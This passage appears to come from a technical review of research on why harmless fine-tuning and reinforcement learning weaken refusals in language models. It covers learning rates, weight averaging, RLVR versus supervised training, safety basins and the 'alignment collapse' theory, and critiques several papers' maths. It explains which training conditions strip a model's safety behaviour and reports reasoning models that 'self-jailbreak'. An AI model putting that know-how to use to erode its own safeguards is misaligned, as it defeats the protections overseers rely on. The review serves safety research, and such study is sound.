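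These experiments used models with 1 to 7 billion parameters, so it is an open question whether tuning helps larger models as much.

### The same settings with different data

The choice of data can matter more than the settings. When Kim and colleagues trained the Llama 2 chat model on 15,000 examples from the Orca collection, it complied with none of the 520 harmful requests. With 50,000 examples, it complied with one. Its MT-Bench scores were 4.83 and 5.04, at least as high as those of the default models trained on Dolly and Alpaca. So the model doesn't seem to have needed special tuning to learn from Orca and keep its refusals.

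Orca was only slightly more similar to a public safety dataset than the others were, scoring 0.013 on a scale from 0 to 1, while Dolly scored 0.002 and Alpaca 0.005. Kim and colleagues doubt that such a low score explains much. Hsiung and colleagues also found the opposite pattern, with models losing more safety when the new data resembled the safety data. Another possibility is that Orca's answers, which came from OpenAI's models, may have been closer to what Llama 2 would have written than Dolly's human-written answers were. That would fit Fraser and colleagues' finding that training a model on its own answers does little harm.

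Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025), in *Unforgotten Safety*, found a similarly large effect of the data. Four of them had blamed poor settings in the earlier paper. They used 10,000 examples to teach a pretrained Llama 2 7B to refuse, then fine-tuned it with LoRA on three tasks. They used the same peak learning rate (0.00005), batch size (5) and number of epochs (three) each time. The average ASR on three test sets was 66.0% after maths problems, 46.4% after coding and 6.2% after classifying the sentiment of film reviews.

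The low figure for film reviews may be partly an artefact, because a model trained to answer with one word may also give useless answers to harmful requests. Better settings might have reduced the damage from maths and coding, since the learning rate was fairly high and the batch small. But poor settings can't explain why maths did so much more damage than film reviews, because both used the same settings.

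### A moving average of the weights

Searching for good settings takes many training runs, so Kim and colleagues propose a method that works with the default ones. After every step, it updates an exponential moving average of the weights:

average ← m × average + (1 − m) × current weights

The constant m sets how much of the old average to keep. Kim and colleagues write it as η, which here stands for the learning rate. The method gave the lowest attack success rate in the main comparison, at 2.70% for Dolly and 3.08% for Alpaca. They say it works because the average retains safety information from the original model, but the formula they give doesn't support that explanation.

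In the usual version, as *EMASAM* (2026) describes it, the average is a separate "shadow" copy of the weights. Training continues on the current weights, and the trainer uses the averaged copy at the end. Averaging smooths out random movement, which is useful in fine-tuning because small batches can make the quality of a model's writing swing sharply. Block and Zhang (2025) argue in *EMA Without the Lag* that old weights hold the average back and slow learning. This lag could help safety, since the oldest weights are those of the original model.

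With m = 0.25, however, the average has almost no lag. The original model's share of it is 0.25 after one step, 0.06 after two and about one in a million after ten. By the end of an epoch on Dolly, the average consists almost entirely of the weights from the last three steps. Kim and colleagues give m as 0.1 in their description of the set-up and 0.25 in their comparison of different values, but with 0.1 the original model's share would shrink even faster.

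Other researchers use averages that change much more slowly. *Butterfly Effects of SGD Noise* (2023) recommends a constant of 0.9999, along with a schedule for adjusting it during training. If the constant stayed at 0.9999 throughout, the original weights would still make up 84% of the average after the 1,800 steps of an epoch on Dolly. Such an average could plausibly preserve refusals, but the averaged model would also have learned little of the new task.

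A different reading is that the average replaces the current weights after each step, so that the next step starts from it. A plain gradient step from θ leads to θ − ηg, and averaging then gives

mθ + (1 − m)(θ − ηg) = θ − (1 − m)ηg

This is ordinary training with a lower learning rate. With m = 0.25, the rate falls by a quarter, from 0.00002 to 0.000015. The same is true of AdamW, whose steps are also proportional to the learning rate. A cut of that size might help a little.

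Neither interpretation fits the other results for Dolly. With m = 0.01, averaging should change almost nothing, yet the ASR fell from 15.96% to 10.19%. Averaging every ten steps should slow learning by about a quarter, just as averaging at every step does, but the ASR was 12.69% when averaging every ten steps and 2.70% when averaging at every step. Random variation between runs might explain one of these results, but probably not both.

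The results would make more sense if the experiments mixed in the original model's weights each time, instead of the previous average. In their conclusion, Kim and colleagues do describe applying the momentum "to the original model parameters". Each mixing would then undo a fraction m of all the movement so far. If every step had the same length and direction, and mixing happened every k steps, the model would be at most (1 − m)k/m steps from the original after each mixing.

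| m | Steps between averagings | ASR | MT-Bench | Learning rate if the average replaces the weights | Greatest distance when mixing in the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 | 10.19% | 4.00 | 99% of default | 99 steps |
| 0.25 | 10 | 12.69% | 3.51 | about 75% | 30 steps |
| 0.25 | 5 | 12.12% | 3.56 | about 75% | 15 steps |
| 0.25 | 1 | 2.70% | 4.33 | 75% | 3 steps |
| 0.4 | 1 | 0.0% | 3.29 | 60% | 1.5 steps |

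The ASR is low when the distance limit is only a few steps and much higher when it is 15 steps or more. The top row is slightly out of order, but the ASR follows the distance limit far more closely than it follows the learning rate. If this reading is right, though, a model with m = 0.25 would stay within about three steps of the original however long training lasted. It could learn little from Dolly, and its MT-Bench score would mostly reflect what the original model could already do.

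This is a guess about what the experiments did. Microsoft's page for the paper by Kim and colleagues does not link to code that could confirm or refute it, and Alssum and colleagues did not test a moving average in their follow-up. The low attack success rates may well be real, but it is unclear what produced them or whether the models learned their new task.

Averaging a model's weights with the original weights after fine-tuning can also restore refusals. When Kim and colleagues did this in equal proportions, the ASR appears to have dropped below 3%. In the two-weight example, the same operation moves the model from (½, ½) to (¼, ¼). The safety loss falls from 12.5 to 3.1, but the task loss rises from zero to 0.125 because averaging also undoes half of the learning. Kim and colleagues report that usefulness held fairly steady, but they again measured general usefulness, not performance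 on the new task.

### Staying close to the original weights

Kim and colleagues found that models whose weights had moved further from the original tended to have a higher ASR. An ordinary penalty on that distance lowered the ASR only from 15.96% to 14.42% for Dolly and left it at 18.46% for Alpaca, while the MT-Bench scores dropped to 3.81 and 4.13. A much stronger penalty might have preserved more refusals but interfered more with learning.

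The two-weight example predicts this failure, because the unsafe solution there is closer to the start than the safe one.

Alssum and colleagues tried elastic weight consolidation, which penalises changes to some weights more than others. The penalty multiplies the squared change in each weight by that weight's Fisher information, an estimate of how much the earlier safety training depends on it. The ASR fell from 66.0% to 44.8% after maths training, from 46.4% to 8.7% after coding and from 6.2% to 1.6% after sentiment classification. These reductions are larger than those from the plain distance penalty, although the experiments differ too much for a direct comparison. Coding performance also fell sharply, from 20.7% of test problems solved to 8.5%. Estimating each weight's importance separately may protect many weights that the new task needs to change.

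### Other evidence on learning rate, batch size and warm-up

No one seems to have independently replicated the tuned results, but other groups have varied some of the same settings. Guan and colleagues trained models on harmless examples that they had selected because training on them damages safety. Harmfulness rose to a plateau at learning rates above 0.00005, so they suggest a lower rate as a simple safeguard. With 100 examples, harmfulness peaked at batch sizes between 10 and 20, so a larger batch was not always safer. At a batch size of 100, an epoch is a single step, so any safety at that end of the range may again come from the model learning less.

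*Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on Alpaca with a higher learning rate made a model only slightly less safe but much less helpful. The model had already been trained with a method designed to prevent forgetting, which may have protected its refusals. Kim and colleagues saw nearly the reverse when they added noise to a model's weights. An honest trainer would probably notice a large loss of helpfulness and lower the learning rate, even without thinking about safety. Settings that weaken refusals while everything else seems fine are more dangerous.

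Training settings that look good don't guarantee safety either. Fraser and colleagues found damage in both of their open models after training with LoRA, a learning rate of 0.00002 and a batch size of 64, which are close to the settings Kim and colleagues would recommend. But this evidence is weaker than it appears, because there is doubt about which versions of the models Fraser and colleagues started from.

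Warm-up, which starts training at a very low learning rate and raises it gradually, could plausibly matter too. Without it, AdamW's first step changes nearly every weight by about the full learning rate, however small the gradient is. In 2026, Chen, Wen and colleagues argued in *A Better Start* that warm-up keeps the weights inside the safety basin during the early steps. Warm-up had a large effect on RoBERTa, an older model for classifying text. Its accuracy on QNLI, a task about whether a sentence answers a question, was about chance (50.5%) without warm-up and 90.2% with it.

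However, these experiments measured only accuracy, and RoBERTa has no refusal behaviour that fine-tuning could damage. Alssum and colleagues used warm-up for the first 10% of their training steps and still got an ASR of 66.0% after training on maths problems. They didn't run the same training without warm-up, so warm-up may have helped, but it clearly didn't prevent the damage.

Vishnubhotla and colleagues tried four combinations of LoRA settings for each model and chose between them by accuracy on the new task. Three of the four models gave fewer harmful answers after training on science questions with written-out reasoning. The fourth, Llama 1B, gave slightly more, with its rate of harmful answers rising from 9.4% to 10.8%. An ordinary search for accuracy may therefore lead to fairly safe settings on some tasks, although newer models and milder data could also explain these results.

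Settings also affect how much credit a defence deserves. Vishnubhotla and colleagues compare the papers behind SafeLoRA and SaLoRA, two versions of LoRA designed to preserve refusals. The experiments differed in the layers trained, the width of the LoRA matrices, the learning rate, the number of epochs, the test questions and the judge. If tuning alone can remove much of the damage, a defence that beats a badly tuned baseline may offer no more protection than a lower learning rate would. A fair comparison would tune both the defence and the baseline for the new task before measuring safety.

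## Does reinforcement learning preserve refusals better than supervised fine-tuning?

Reinforcement learning probably preserves refusals better than supervised fine-tuning when the new task is maths or coding, where a program can check the answers. But some models have become less safe after reinforcement learning, and the main theoretical argument in its favour explains less than it seems to.

### Copying answers or reweighting them

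Supervised fine-tuning makes the trainer's answers more probable, even if the model was very unlikely to write them. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the trainer supplies only the prompts and a way to check answers. The model writes several answers to a maths problem, a program gives each a reward of 1 if right and 0 if wrong, and training makes the right ones more probable. A common algorithm, GRPO, compares each reward with the average for its group of answers, so the model learns nothing from a problem if every answer in the group is wrong. RLVR is also little use for teaching a firm's house style, because no simple program can check for it.

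The trainer's problem is usually

maximise average r − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

This is the RLHF problem from earlier without the cost of harm, and the reference model π_ref is now the model before RLVR. The best policy therefore has the same form:

π(answer) = π_ref(answer) × exp(r/β) / Z

Z is the average of exp(r/β) over the reference model's answers, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. The probability of every right answer to a problem rises by the same factor, so if the reference model wrote one right answer twice as often as another, the best policy does too.

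### When reweighting leaves safety unchanged

Cho, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, used this result to argue that RLVR can improve a model without making it less safe. Let s be the safety of an answer, from 0 to 1, and let w = exp(r/β). The average safety of the best policy is

average(s × w) / average(w)

with both averages taken over the reference model's answers. By the definition of covariance, average(s × w) equals average(s) × average(w) + cov(s, w). Dividing by average(w) and subtracting the original average safety leaves

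change in average safety = cov(s, w) / average(w)

The theorem presents this as an upper bound, but the proof shows that it is exact. If passing the check is independent of safety, the covariance is zero and average safety stays the same.

Suppose half of a model's answers pass the check, and w is 2 for answers that pass and 1 for answers that fail. After reweighting, two-thirds of the answers are passing ones. If passing and failing answers are equally safe, average safety doesn't change. If their average safety scores are 0.8 and 1.0 respectively, the covariance between w and safety is −0.05 and the average of w is 1.5, so average safety falls by 0.05/1.5 ≈ 0.033, from 0.90 to 0.87.

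The factor of 2 in this example requires a β of about 1.44, but Cho and colleagues trained their own models with a β of 0.0001 or 0.001. Even at 0.001, w is e¹⁰⁰⁰ for a right answer, so the KL penalty hardly restrains the best policy. That policy would give almost only right answers, and average safety in the example would fall to 0.80.

Cho and colleagues also prove a worst-case limit for when independence fails. Safety can change by at most the square root of the χ² divergence, which is the average of (π/π_ref)² over the reference model's answers, minus 1. If half of the reference model's answers pass and the best policy gives only those, the limit is 1, which is no constraint because safety runs from 0 to 1.

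A more basic difficulty is that the formula applies to one prompt at a time, and the training prompts are maths problems, to which almost any answer is harmless. Cho and colleagues suggest giving no reward outside the task, which would make w the same for every answer to a harmful request and leave the model's refusals unchanged. But training averages the reward and the KL penalty over the training prompts only, so a model that refuses every harmful request can get the same score as one that refuses none, just as in ordinary fine-tuning.

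If prompts didn't share weights, supervised fine-tuning on maths problems wouldn't need to affect refusals either. Any advantage of RLVR must therefore come from how training changes the shared weights, which the formula doesn't describe.

### What the experiments found

Cho and colleagues compared six RLVR models, five trained on maths and one on coding, with the models they started from. All six were Qwen2.5 models with 7 or 32 billion parameters. The comparison also included two public maths models trained with supervised fine-tuning, OpenThinker and s1.1, both built on the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 chat model. The safety tests used 1,000 prompts from BeaverTails, plus four smaller sets on hate speech, controversial topics, physical safety and other harmful questions. A classifier marked each answer as harmful or not.

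The rate of harmful answers fell by an average of 3.2 percentage points after RLVR and rose by 24.8 points after supervised fine-tuning. These are some of the results for the 32-billion-parameter models, with accuracy on MATH500 and on AIME24, a set of harder competition problems:

| Model | Harmful, BeaverTails | Harmful, hate speech | Harmful, physical safety | MATH500 | AIME24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
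| Original chat model | 9.9% | 6.7% | 16% | 81.6% | 13.3% |
| After RLVR | 15.7% | 6.7% | 14% | 82.2% | 16.7% |
| OpenThinker (supervised) | 27.5% | 5.6% | 35% | 93.2% | 60.0% |
| s1.1 (supervised) | 50.3% | 20.2% | 29% | 91.6% | 53.3% |

The average fall in harmful answers after RLVR is misleading. It comes from two models built on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which gave harmful answers to 62.6% of the BeaverTails prompts even before RLVR and so had few refusals to lose. Without those two models, harmful answers rose by about 2.4 points on average. For the 32-billion-parameter chat model alone, the rise across all five tests was about 4 points, far smaller than the 24.8 points after supervised fine-tuning from the same starting model.

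However, the supervised models also learned far more maths. RLVR barely changed the chat model's score on MATH500, so the model may have kept its refusals partly because training hardly changed it. Two other RLVR models improved from about 64% to about 80% on MATH500, but they started from models without chat training. No RLVR maths model both started with strong refusals and improved greatly. The ability tests covered only maths, so they don't show how much the coding model learned.

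### Comparisons on the same task

A fairer test trains the same chat models on the same problems with both methods. *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment* (Elcock, Shen and colleagues, 2026) did this with four Qwen and Llama models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, using maths or coding problems, and measured 15 kinds of behaviour, including refusal, truthfulness and bias. The average change was 4.96 percentage points after supervised fine-tuning and 1.53 after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Of the 60 combinations of model and behaviour, 18 clearly shifted by more than five points after supervised fine-tuning and three did after RLVR.

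These figures measure change in either direction, and about half of the changes after supervised fine-tuning were improvements. All three clear shifts after RLVR were in Llama 3.1 8B, which resisted jailbreaks better and endorsed fewer stereotypes but invented more facts. So RLVR seems to preserve a model's existing behaviour, good or bad.

Adding a KL penalty to supervised fine-tuning narrowed the gap. On two of the models, the average change fell from 4.68 points with no penalty to 2.29 with the strongest penalty. The penalty also undid some of the improvements.

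Some of the apparent advantage of RLVR in other studies may come from the kind of task used. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that supervised fine-tuning on task data mostly left refusals within a few points of where they started, although GSM8K raised harmful compliance by 23 to 35 points in a 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model. Fine-tuning on Alpaca, a general instruction dataset, weakened refusals in all 21 LoRA runs, with a median rise in harmful compliance of 22 points. RLVR needs checkable answers, so researchers seldom use it on data like Alpaca. Comparing RLVR on maths with supervised fine-tuning on general instructions would therefore exaggerate the difference between the methods. A difference in tasks can't explain the gap that Elcock and colleagues found, because they used the same tasks for both methods.

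### Why learning from its own answers may protect a model

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, give the best evidence that RLVR doesn't preserve other abilities merely by teaching less. They trained Llama and Qwen chat models on one task and measured the average loss of accuracy on several others, including two safety test sets. The supervised runs used answers from a larger Llama model. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B, in percentage points:

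| New task | Gain, supervised | Loss elsewhere, supervised | Gain, RLVR | Loss elsewhere, RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Arithmetic puzzles (Countdown) | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |

On two of the three tasks, the RLVR model learned more than the supervised model and lost nothing on average. The supervised model's losses on those tasks look like bad selection, because training could reach a model that learned more and lost less. But the averages combine refusals with other skills such as maths, so they don't show how much of the loss was in safety.

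Chen, Razin and colleagues attribute reinforcement learning's milder forgetting to *on-policy* data, meaning answers that the current model writes during training. Supervised fine-tuning on answers the original model wrote once, before training, still caused severe forgetting, but the forgetting was mild or absent when the model wrote new answers at the start of every epoch. The KL penalty doesn't seem to be the reason, since removing it made little difference in most of the runs. This fits the tiny values of β that Cho and colleagues used.

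That seems to conflict with the results of Fraser and colleagues, who preserved most of a model's safety by training it on its own original answers. One possible reason is that Chen, Razin and colleagues used a learning rate five times higher in their small-model experiments. They found that a lower rate reduced forgetting, but the model also learned the task less well.

*On-policy* training may help because it requires a smaller change. If a model already solves a set of problems half the time, it can learn to solve them every time by shifting its probability to the correct answers it already gives. The KL divergence of the new model from the old one is then log 2, or 0.69. If the model instead learns to give only an outside answer that it would have written one time in a million, the divergence is 13.8. *RL's Razor* (2025) reports that the divergence on the new task predicts how much a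 model forgets, and that on-policy methods reach the same accuracy with less divergence. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* found that safety scores fell as the divergence grew during fine-tuning on GSM8K, though less so in larger models.

Divergence and forgetting were only loosely related, with a correlation of 0.52 across the experiments of Chen, Razin and colleagues. Training a small Llama model on its own MMLU answers produced less divergence but more forgetting than training it on a larger model's answers. In a simulation, reinforcement learning also began to cause forgetting when the new task was far from anything the model already did.

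### Reasoning models that stopped refusing

Several reasoning models refuse much less than the chat models they came from. In *Self-Jailbreaking*, Yong and Bach (2025) tested models that had learned to reason from harmless maths, science or coding problems. Attack success rates on StrongREJECT's prompts rose from below 5% in the original models to between 60% and 95% in the reasoning models. The measure is strict, since any answer that scores above 1 out of 5 counts as harmful, but the increase is still very large.

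Most of these models had learned by supervised fine-tuning, but Yong and Bach list two as trained only by reinforcement learning. One, a 1.5-billion-parameter Nemotron model, is a weak counterexample because Nvidia built it on a model that had already learned from DeepSeek-R1's answers by supervised fine-tuning. The other, a 14-billion-parameter model called UniReason, is listed only as starting from "Qwen3", which could mean either the pretrained or the chat version. If it was the chat version, UniReason is a serious counterexample.

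*Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (Kini, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) found that whether reinforcement learning or supervised fine-tuning did better depended on the behaviour measured. With neutral instructions, toxicity was 17.7% for the original chat models, 31.4% for models trained with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, and 41.9% for models trained by supervised fine-tuning on written-out reasoning. But the GRPO models gave stereotyped answers 14.4% of the time, compared with 4.9% for the chat models and 4.5% for the supervised ones. The fall in safety from 80% to 20% that the paper also reports is for models trained to imitate a stronger reasoning model.

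As with Nemotron, this comparison does not separate the effects of reinforcement learning from those of supervised training. At least one of the GRPO models, DeepScaleR-1.5B, started from a model already trained on DeepSeek-R1's answers, so its differences from the original chat model include the effects of that training.

Writing out reasoning can also make a model's answers less safe without any change to its weights. Latif and colleagues tested four Qwen3 models that can answer with or without visible reasoning. Turning reasoning on raised the rate of unsafe final answers at every size. The rate rose from 31.7% to 40.8% for the 1.7-billion-parameter model and from 18.3% to 20.0% for the largest, though the largest model's increase could be due to chance. So if a reasoning model refuses less often than a chat model, the training method may be only part of the reason.

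### When the reward and refusal are linked

The independence assumption fails most clearly when declining to answer is sometimes correct but never earns a reward. Song, Shi and Zhao (2025) found in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* that standard reinforcement learning could reduce a model's refusals of unanswerable maths questions by more than 80%. Making 10% of the training problems unanswerable restored much of the lost refusal behaviour, with little loss of accuracy on solvable problems. Declining an impossible problem is different from refusing a harmful request, but a reward that favoured compliance with harmful requests would make the covariance negative and reverse the argument for safety.

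Training with a harmless reward can also change behaviour that ordinary refusal tests don't measure. In *Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Search Misaligns Instruction-Tuning*, Yang, Padarha and colleagues (2025) found that models trained to search for information refused harmful requests about as often as before, but their searches could become much less safe.

Results from the Olmo 3 models suggest that the choice of reward may strongly affect how often a model answers unsafely after reinforcement learning. The Allen Institute trained several versions by reinforcement learning directly from the pretrained model. On SORRY-Bench, Latif and colleagues found that the rate of unsafe answers was 10.3% for the version trained to follow instructions, 25.7% for coding, 35.1% for maths and 55.7% for general chat. However, these versions differ in their training prompts as well as their rewards,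 and the pretrained model had no safety training to preserve.

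## Can training that starts out harmless drift into a loss of refusals?

Fine-tuning can begin in a direction that doesn't affect refusals and still end up weakening them, even in a model with only two weights. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* that this kind of drift explains why harmless data make real models less safe, and that it is inevitable under certain conditions. However, they haven't shown that it happens in real fine-tuning, and other measurements suggest that the drift starts immediately.

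### The safety basin

Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, tested how far a model's weights can change before it stops refusing harmful requests. They used four open chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They moved each model's weights in small steps along a random direction and gave the model 80 harmful AdvBench requests at each step. Moving 0.1 along this direction changed each layer by a tenth of its overall size.

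The models kept refusing up to a certain distance, after which the attack success rate (ASR) rose almost vertically. Peng and colleagues called the region within that distance the *safety basin*. It was wider for the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model than for the 7-billion-parameter version. The basin is also wider on some sides than on others. When they moved the smaller model by 0.25 in one direction along a random line, it could still add up a company's spending but also gave instructions for spreading computer viruses. When they moved it equally far in the opposite direction, it refused to help with viruses but could no longer do the sum.

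Peng and colleagues thought this shape was unique to safety, because scores on tests of maths, history and policy changed more gradually. But Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, found similar basins for maths, coding and general knowledge in other models. The sharp edges disappeared when they scored models by the probabilities of answers rather than marking each answer right or wrong. Refusals can therefore seem to collapse even though the underlying change is gradual. A model that always gives its most likely response keeps refusing as the probability of refusal falls from 0.99 to 0.51, then complies once it falls slightly further. Chen, Wei and colleagues doubt that this explains the whole effect, because models inside the basin often worded their answers differently and still got them right.

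Peng and colleagues also traced the paths of actual fine-tuning runs. Five epochs on 100 harmful examples took the smaller Llama 2 chat model out of the basin, and its ASR rose to 95.4% on the full set of 520 AdvBench requests. With 100 safe examples mixed in, the model stayed in the basin and kept refusing. They didn't trace a run on harmless data alone, so this doesn't show that models trained on Dolly or Alpaca leave the basin.

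### Why a random change should do little harm

Refusals seem to depend on a small part of the model. Springer and colleagues cite earlier work in which removing a particular 3% of the weights destroyed a model's safety, while removing a random 3% had little effect. If only a few directions in the space of weights matter for safety, a change unrelated to safety should barely move the weights along them. If d of the n directions are sensitive, a random change has, on average, d/n of its squared length in them. With a thousand sensitive directions out of 7 billion, that is one part in 7 million.

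The distances make it harder to explain why training on Dolly weakened the Llama 2 chat model's refusals. In the noise experiment by Kim and colleagues, the model had lost its refusals by the time the noise reached a standard deviation of 0.004, which is a distance of about 330 across its 6.7 billion weights. One AdamW step at a learning rate of 0.00002 moves the weights about 1.6. If steps of that length pointed in random directions, they would mostly cancel out, and the 1,800 steps of an epoch on Dolly would leave the model only about 70 from where it started.

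The simplest answer is that training steps aren't random. Peng et al. point out that a training path occupies very few dimensions, so a random direction is nearly at right angles to it. But if the gradient from harmless data overlaps even slightly with a sensitive direction, the movements in that direction add up instead of cancelling. He et al. looked for such an overlap by comparing the gradients of list questions with those of harmful examples, though the similarity they found was tiny. Springer et al. accept that such an overlap would do damage from the first step, but they concentrate on the harder case, in which there is no overlap at the start.

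### How the path can bend

Springer and colleagues measure safety by the average log-probability that a model gives to ideal answers. They assume that the original model already gives every answer its ideal probability, so fine-tuning can't improve on it. For a small change Δθ in the weights,

safety loss ≈ ½ Δθᵀ F Δθ

where F is the matrix of Fisher information. Moving a distance y in a direction with Fisher information λ costs ½λy², so F gives the local safety cost of moving in each direction.

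Springer and colleagues' *Alignment Instability Condition* combines three properties. A few directions account for nearly all the Fisher information, so alignment is sensitive mainly to movement in those directions. The task gradient has almost no component in them when training starts. As the weights follow the gradient, it turns towards the sensitive directions, which they call *curvature coupling*.

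Let t be the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps. With very small steps, the weights early in training are

θ(t) ≈ θ₀ − tg + ½t²Hg

Here g is the task gradient at the start and H is the task loss's curvature matrix. If g has no component in the sensitive directions, the term in t does not affect safety. But Hg may have such a component, in which case movement in those directions grows as t². The safety loss depends on the square of that movement, so it grows as t⁴.

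Two weights, x and y, are enough to see this happen. Both start at zero, and the losses are

task loss = ½(x − 1)² + cxy + ½y²

safety loss = ½λy²

The number c sets the strength of the coupling. The slope of the task loss is x − 1 + cy in the x direction and cx + y in the y direction. At the start these are −1 and 0, so the first step raises x and leaves y alone. But once x is above zero, the slope in y is no longer zero, and y starts to move. Early in training x is about t, so y changes at a rate of about −ct. This gives

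y ≈ −ct²/2

safety loss ≈ λc²t⁴/8

With λ = 100 and c = 0.5, the formula and the exact solution compare as follows:

| t | Safety loss by the t⁴ formula | Exact safety loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0003 | 0.0003 |
| 0.2 | 0.005 | 0.004 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 3.1 | 0.90 |
| End of training | grows without limit | 22.2 |

At a learning rate of 0.01, t = 0.1 is ten steps. Checking the model then would reveal almost no damage, but the next ten steps multiply the safety loss by about 14. If c = 0, y never moves and the safety loss stays at zero however long training lasts.

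Gradient descent moves y here because doing so reduces the task loss, which is lowest at (4/3, −2/3). Keeping y at zero would still allow three-quarters of the possible reduction in task loss without reducing safety, but the last quarter conflicts with safety. So even though the path bends, we still have to ask whether the task and the refusals conflict.

In this example, checking the gradient only once, before training, gives false reassurance because there is no y component yet to find or remove. Removing the y component at every step would keep this model safe. In a real model, the sensitive directions may change as the weights change, and Springer and colleagues argue that a trainer would have to keep recalculating them.

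### Is the drift inevitable?

Springer and colleagues describe the loss of safety as "structurally inevitable" when their condition holds. But the condition includes the coupling that bends the path, so the theorem does not establish how often real fine-tuning meets that condition. In the example, whether the path bends depends on whether c is zero. Springer and colleagues did not measure the coupling in any language model because they thought it would take too much computation.

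Even with coupling, the fourth-power law holds only for a while. If the task gradient has a small sensitive component ε at the start, y moves by about εt + ct²/2. The εt term is larger until t = 2ε/c, and until then the safety loss grows roughly as t². With c = 0.5 and an ε of only 0.05, this lasts until t = 0.2, when the t⁴ formula is already about 30% too high.

*NeuronGuard* (2026) reports a negative dot product between task and safety gradients in a large fraction of fine-tuning steps. This is some evidence that the two conflict in ordinary training, and it may be a sign that they overlap from early on. But two unrelated directions also have a negative dot product half the time, so the size of the overlap matters more than its sign.

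The proof of the fourth-power law has a gap too. It shows that the safety loss is at least some multiple of t⁴, minus an error that may be as large as a multiple of t³. When t is small, t³ is much bigger than t⁴ (0.001 against 0.0001 at t = 0.1), so the lower bound can be negative. A negative bound is uninformative because the safety loss can't be below zero anyway.

A small change to the example shows that the gap matters. Suppose the safety loss is ½λ(y + ½cx²)². The initial Fisher information, task gradient and coupling are unchanged, but the safest weights now lie along a curve that bends the same way as the training path, and the model nearly follows it. At t = 0.1 the safety loss is about a thousandth of its value in the original example, and early in training it grows as t⁶. In an appendix on sensitive directions that turn during training, Springer and colleagues do require that the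 drift outpace the turning. This condition would also have to be checked by measurement before calling the loss of refusals inevitable.

Assuming that the original model is perfect also guarantees the conclusion that change can only hurt. Real models are imperfect, and training makes some of them safer. In experiments by Vishnubhotla and colleagues, Qwen3 4B gave far fewer harmful answers after training on GSM8K.

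### What the experiments tested

Springer and colleagues tested whether a few directions account for most of the Fisher information. They took the gradients of 100 safe answers, compressed the gradient for each weight matrix to 4,096 numbers, and found that a small number of directions dominated. The sample size guarantees some of this concentration, because a matrix built from 100 gradients can have at most 100 directions with nonzero Fisher information.

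Other work makes the same property more plausible. *Safety at One Shot* (2026) reports that the gradient from a single refusal example points in much the same direction as the gradient from a whole batch, with a similarity above 0.8. Guo and colleagues found that safety depends on fewer directions than general usefulness does. But they also found that safety training made the Fisher information for safety much smaller and flatter, and that harmless fine-tuning then sharpened it again in some layers. If this holds, drift may weaken safety only slightly at first and more later, and a Fisher matrix calculated before fine-tuning would not reflect that change.

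To connect the theory with behaviour, Springer and colleagues fine-tuned two small models on seven datasets. Gemini 2.5 Flash then scored their answers to 520 harmful requests from 1 (safest) to 5:

| Training data | Qwen3 1.7B, LoRA | Qwen3 1.7B, full | Llama 3.2 3B, LoRA | Llama 3.2 3B, full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.24 | 1.24 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| Summaries of dialogues | 2.07 | 2.15 | 1.10 | 1.77 |
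| 100 random GSM8K problems | 3.63 | 3.42 | 1.10 | 1.38 |
| 100 random Alpaca examples | 2.68 | 2.92 | 1.31 | 1.76 |
| 100 Alpaca examples selected to do damage | 3.15 | 3.68 | 1.18 | 3.70 |
| Bad medical advice | 3.92 | 3.86 | 2.46 | 3.65 |
| Risky financial advice | 3.94 | 3.78 | 4.71 | 3.82 |
| Openly harmful answers | 4.55 | 3.98 | 4.89 | 4.51 |

Springer and colleagues write that all the fine-tuning made the models more harmful, but their figures include two exceptions. With LoRA, the Llama model's harmfulness score was 1.11 before training and 1.10 after training on either maths or summaries. That drop is too small to count as an improvement, but the model did not become more harmful. Training on the same 100 maths problems raised Qwen's score from 1.24 to 3.63, so the damage depends heavily on the model.

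Full fine-tuning took the Llama model to 1.76 on 100 random Alpaca examples and to 3.70 on 100 selected ones, which seems to conflict with their claim that better data can't fix the fragility. The training settings may also have contributed, since the batches were small and the learning rates (0.00005 for Llama and 0.0001 for Qwen) were higher than the one Kim and colleagues blamed for much of the damage in their own experiments.

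Springer and colleagues calculated an *overlap score* for each fine-tuned model, roughly the safety loss that ½ΔθᵀFΔθ predicts from the total change in the weights. In full fine-tuning, the more damaging datasets generally had higher scores, although the selected Alpaca examples did not stand out clearly from the harmless data. With LoRA, the scores had no clear relationship to the damage. Springer and colleagues suggest that LoRA introduces new directions that the original Fisher information doesn't cover, or that coupling matters more with LoRA.

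A high overlap score shows that the model ended up far along the sensitive directions, but not whether the path bent or the gradient pointed that way from the start. Testing the fourth-power law would require measuring the safety loss at several moments early in training and checking whether it grows about sixteenfold each time t doubles. Trainers also can't use the overlap score as the advance warning that Springer and colleagues hope for, because computing it requires the weights of the fine-tuned model.

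### Measurements of drift during training

In May 2026, Wang, Zhang and colleagues published measurements of how a model's weights move during harmless fine-tuning. To identify a dangerous direction, they first fine-tuned a model on 3,000 unsafe examples and took the resulting change in its weights. They obtained a safety direction in a similar way, using preference training on safety data. Moving a model's weights along the danger direction made it steadily less safe, and moving them along the safety direction made it safer.

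Three chat models were then trained with LoRA on 5,000 examples from either Dolly or Alpaca. In all six combinations of model and dataset, the weights moved steadily further along the danger direction but hardly at all along the safety direction, and the models' safety scores fell.

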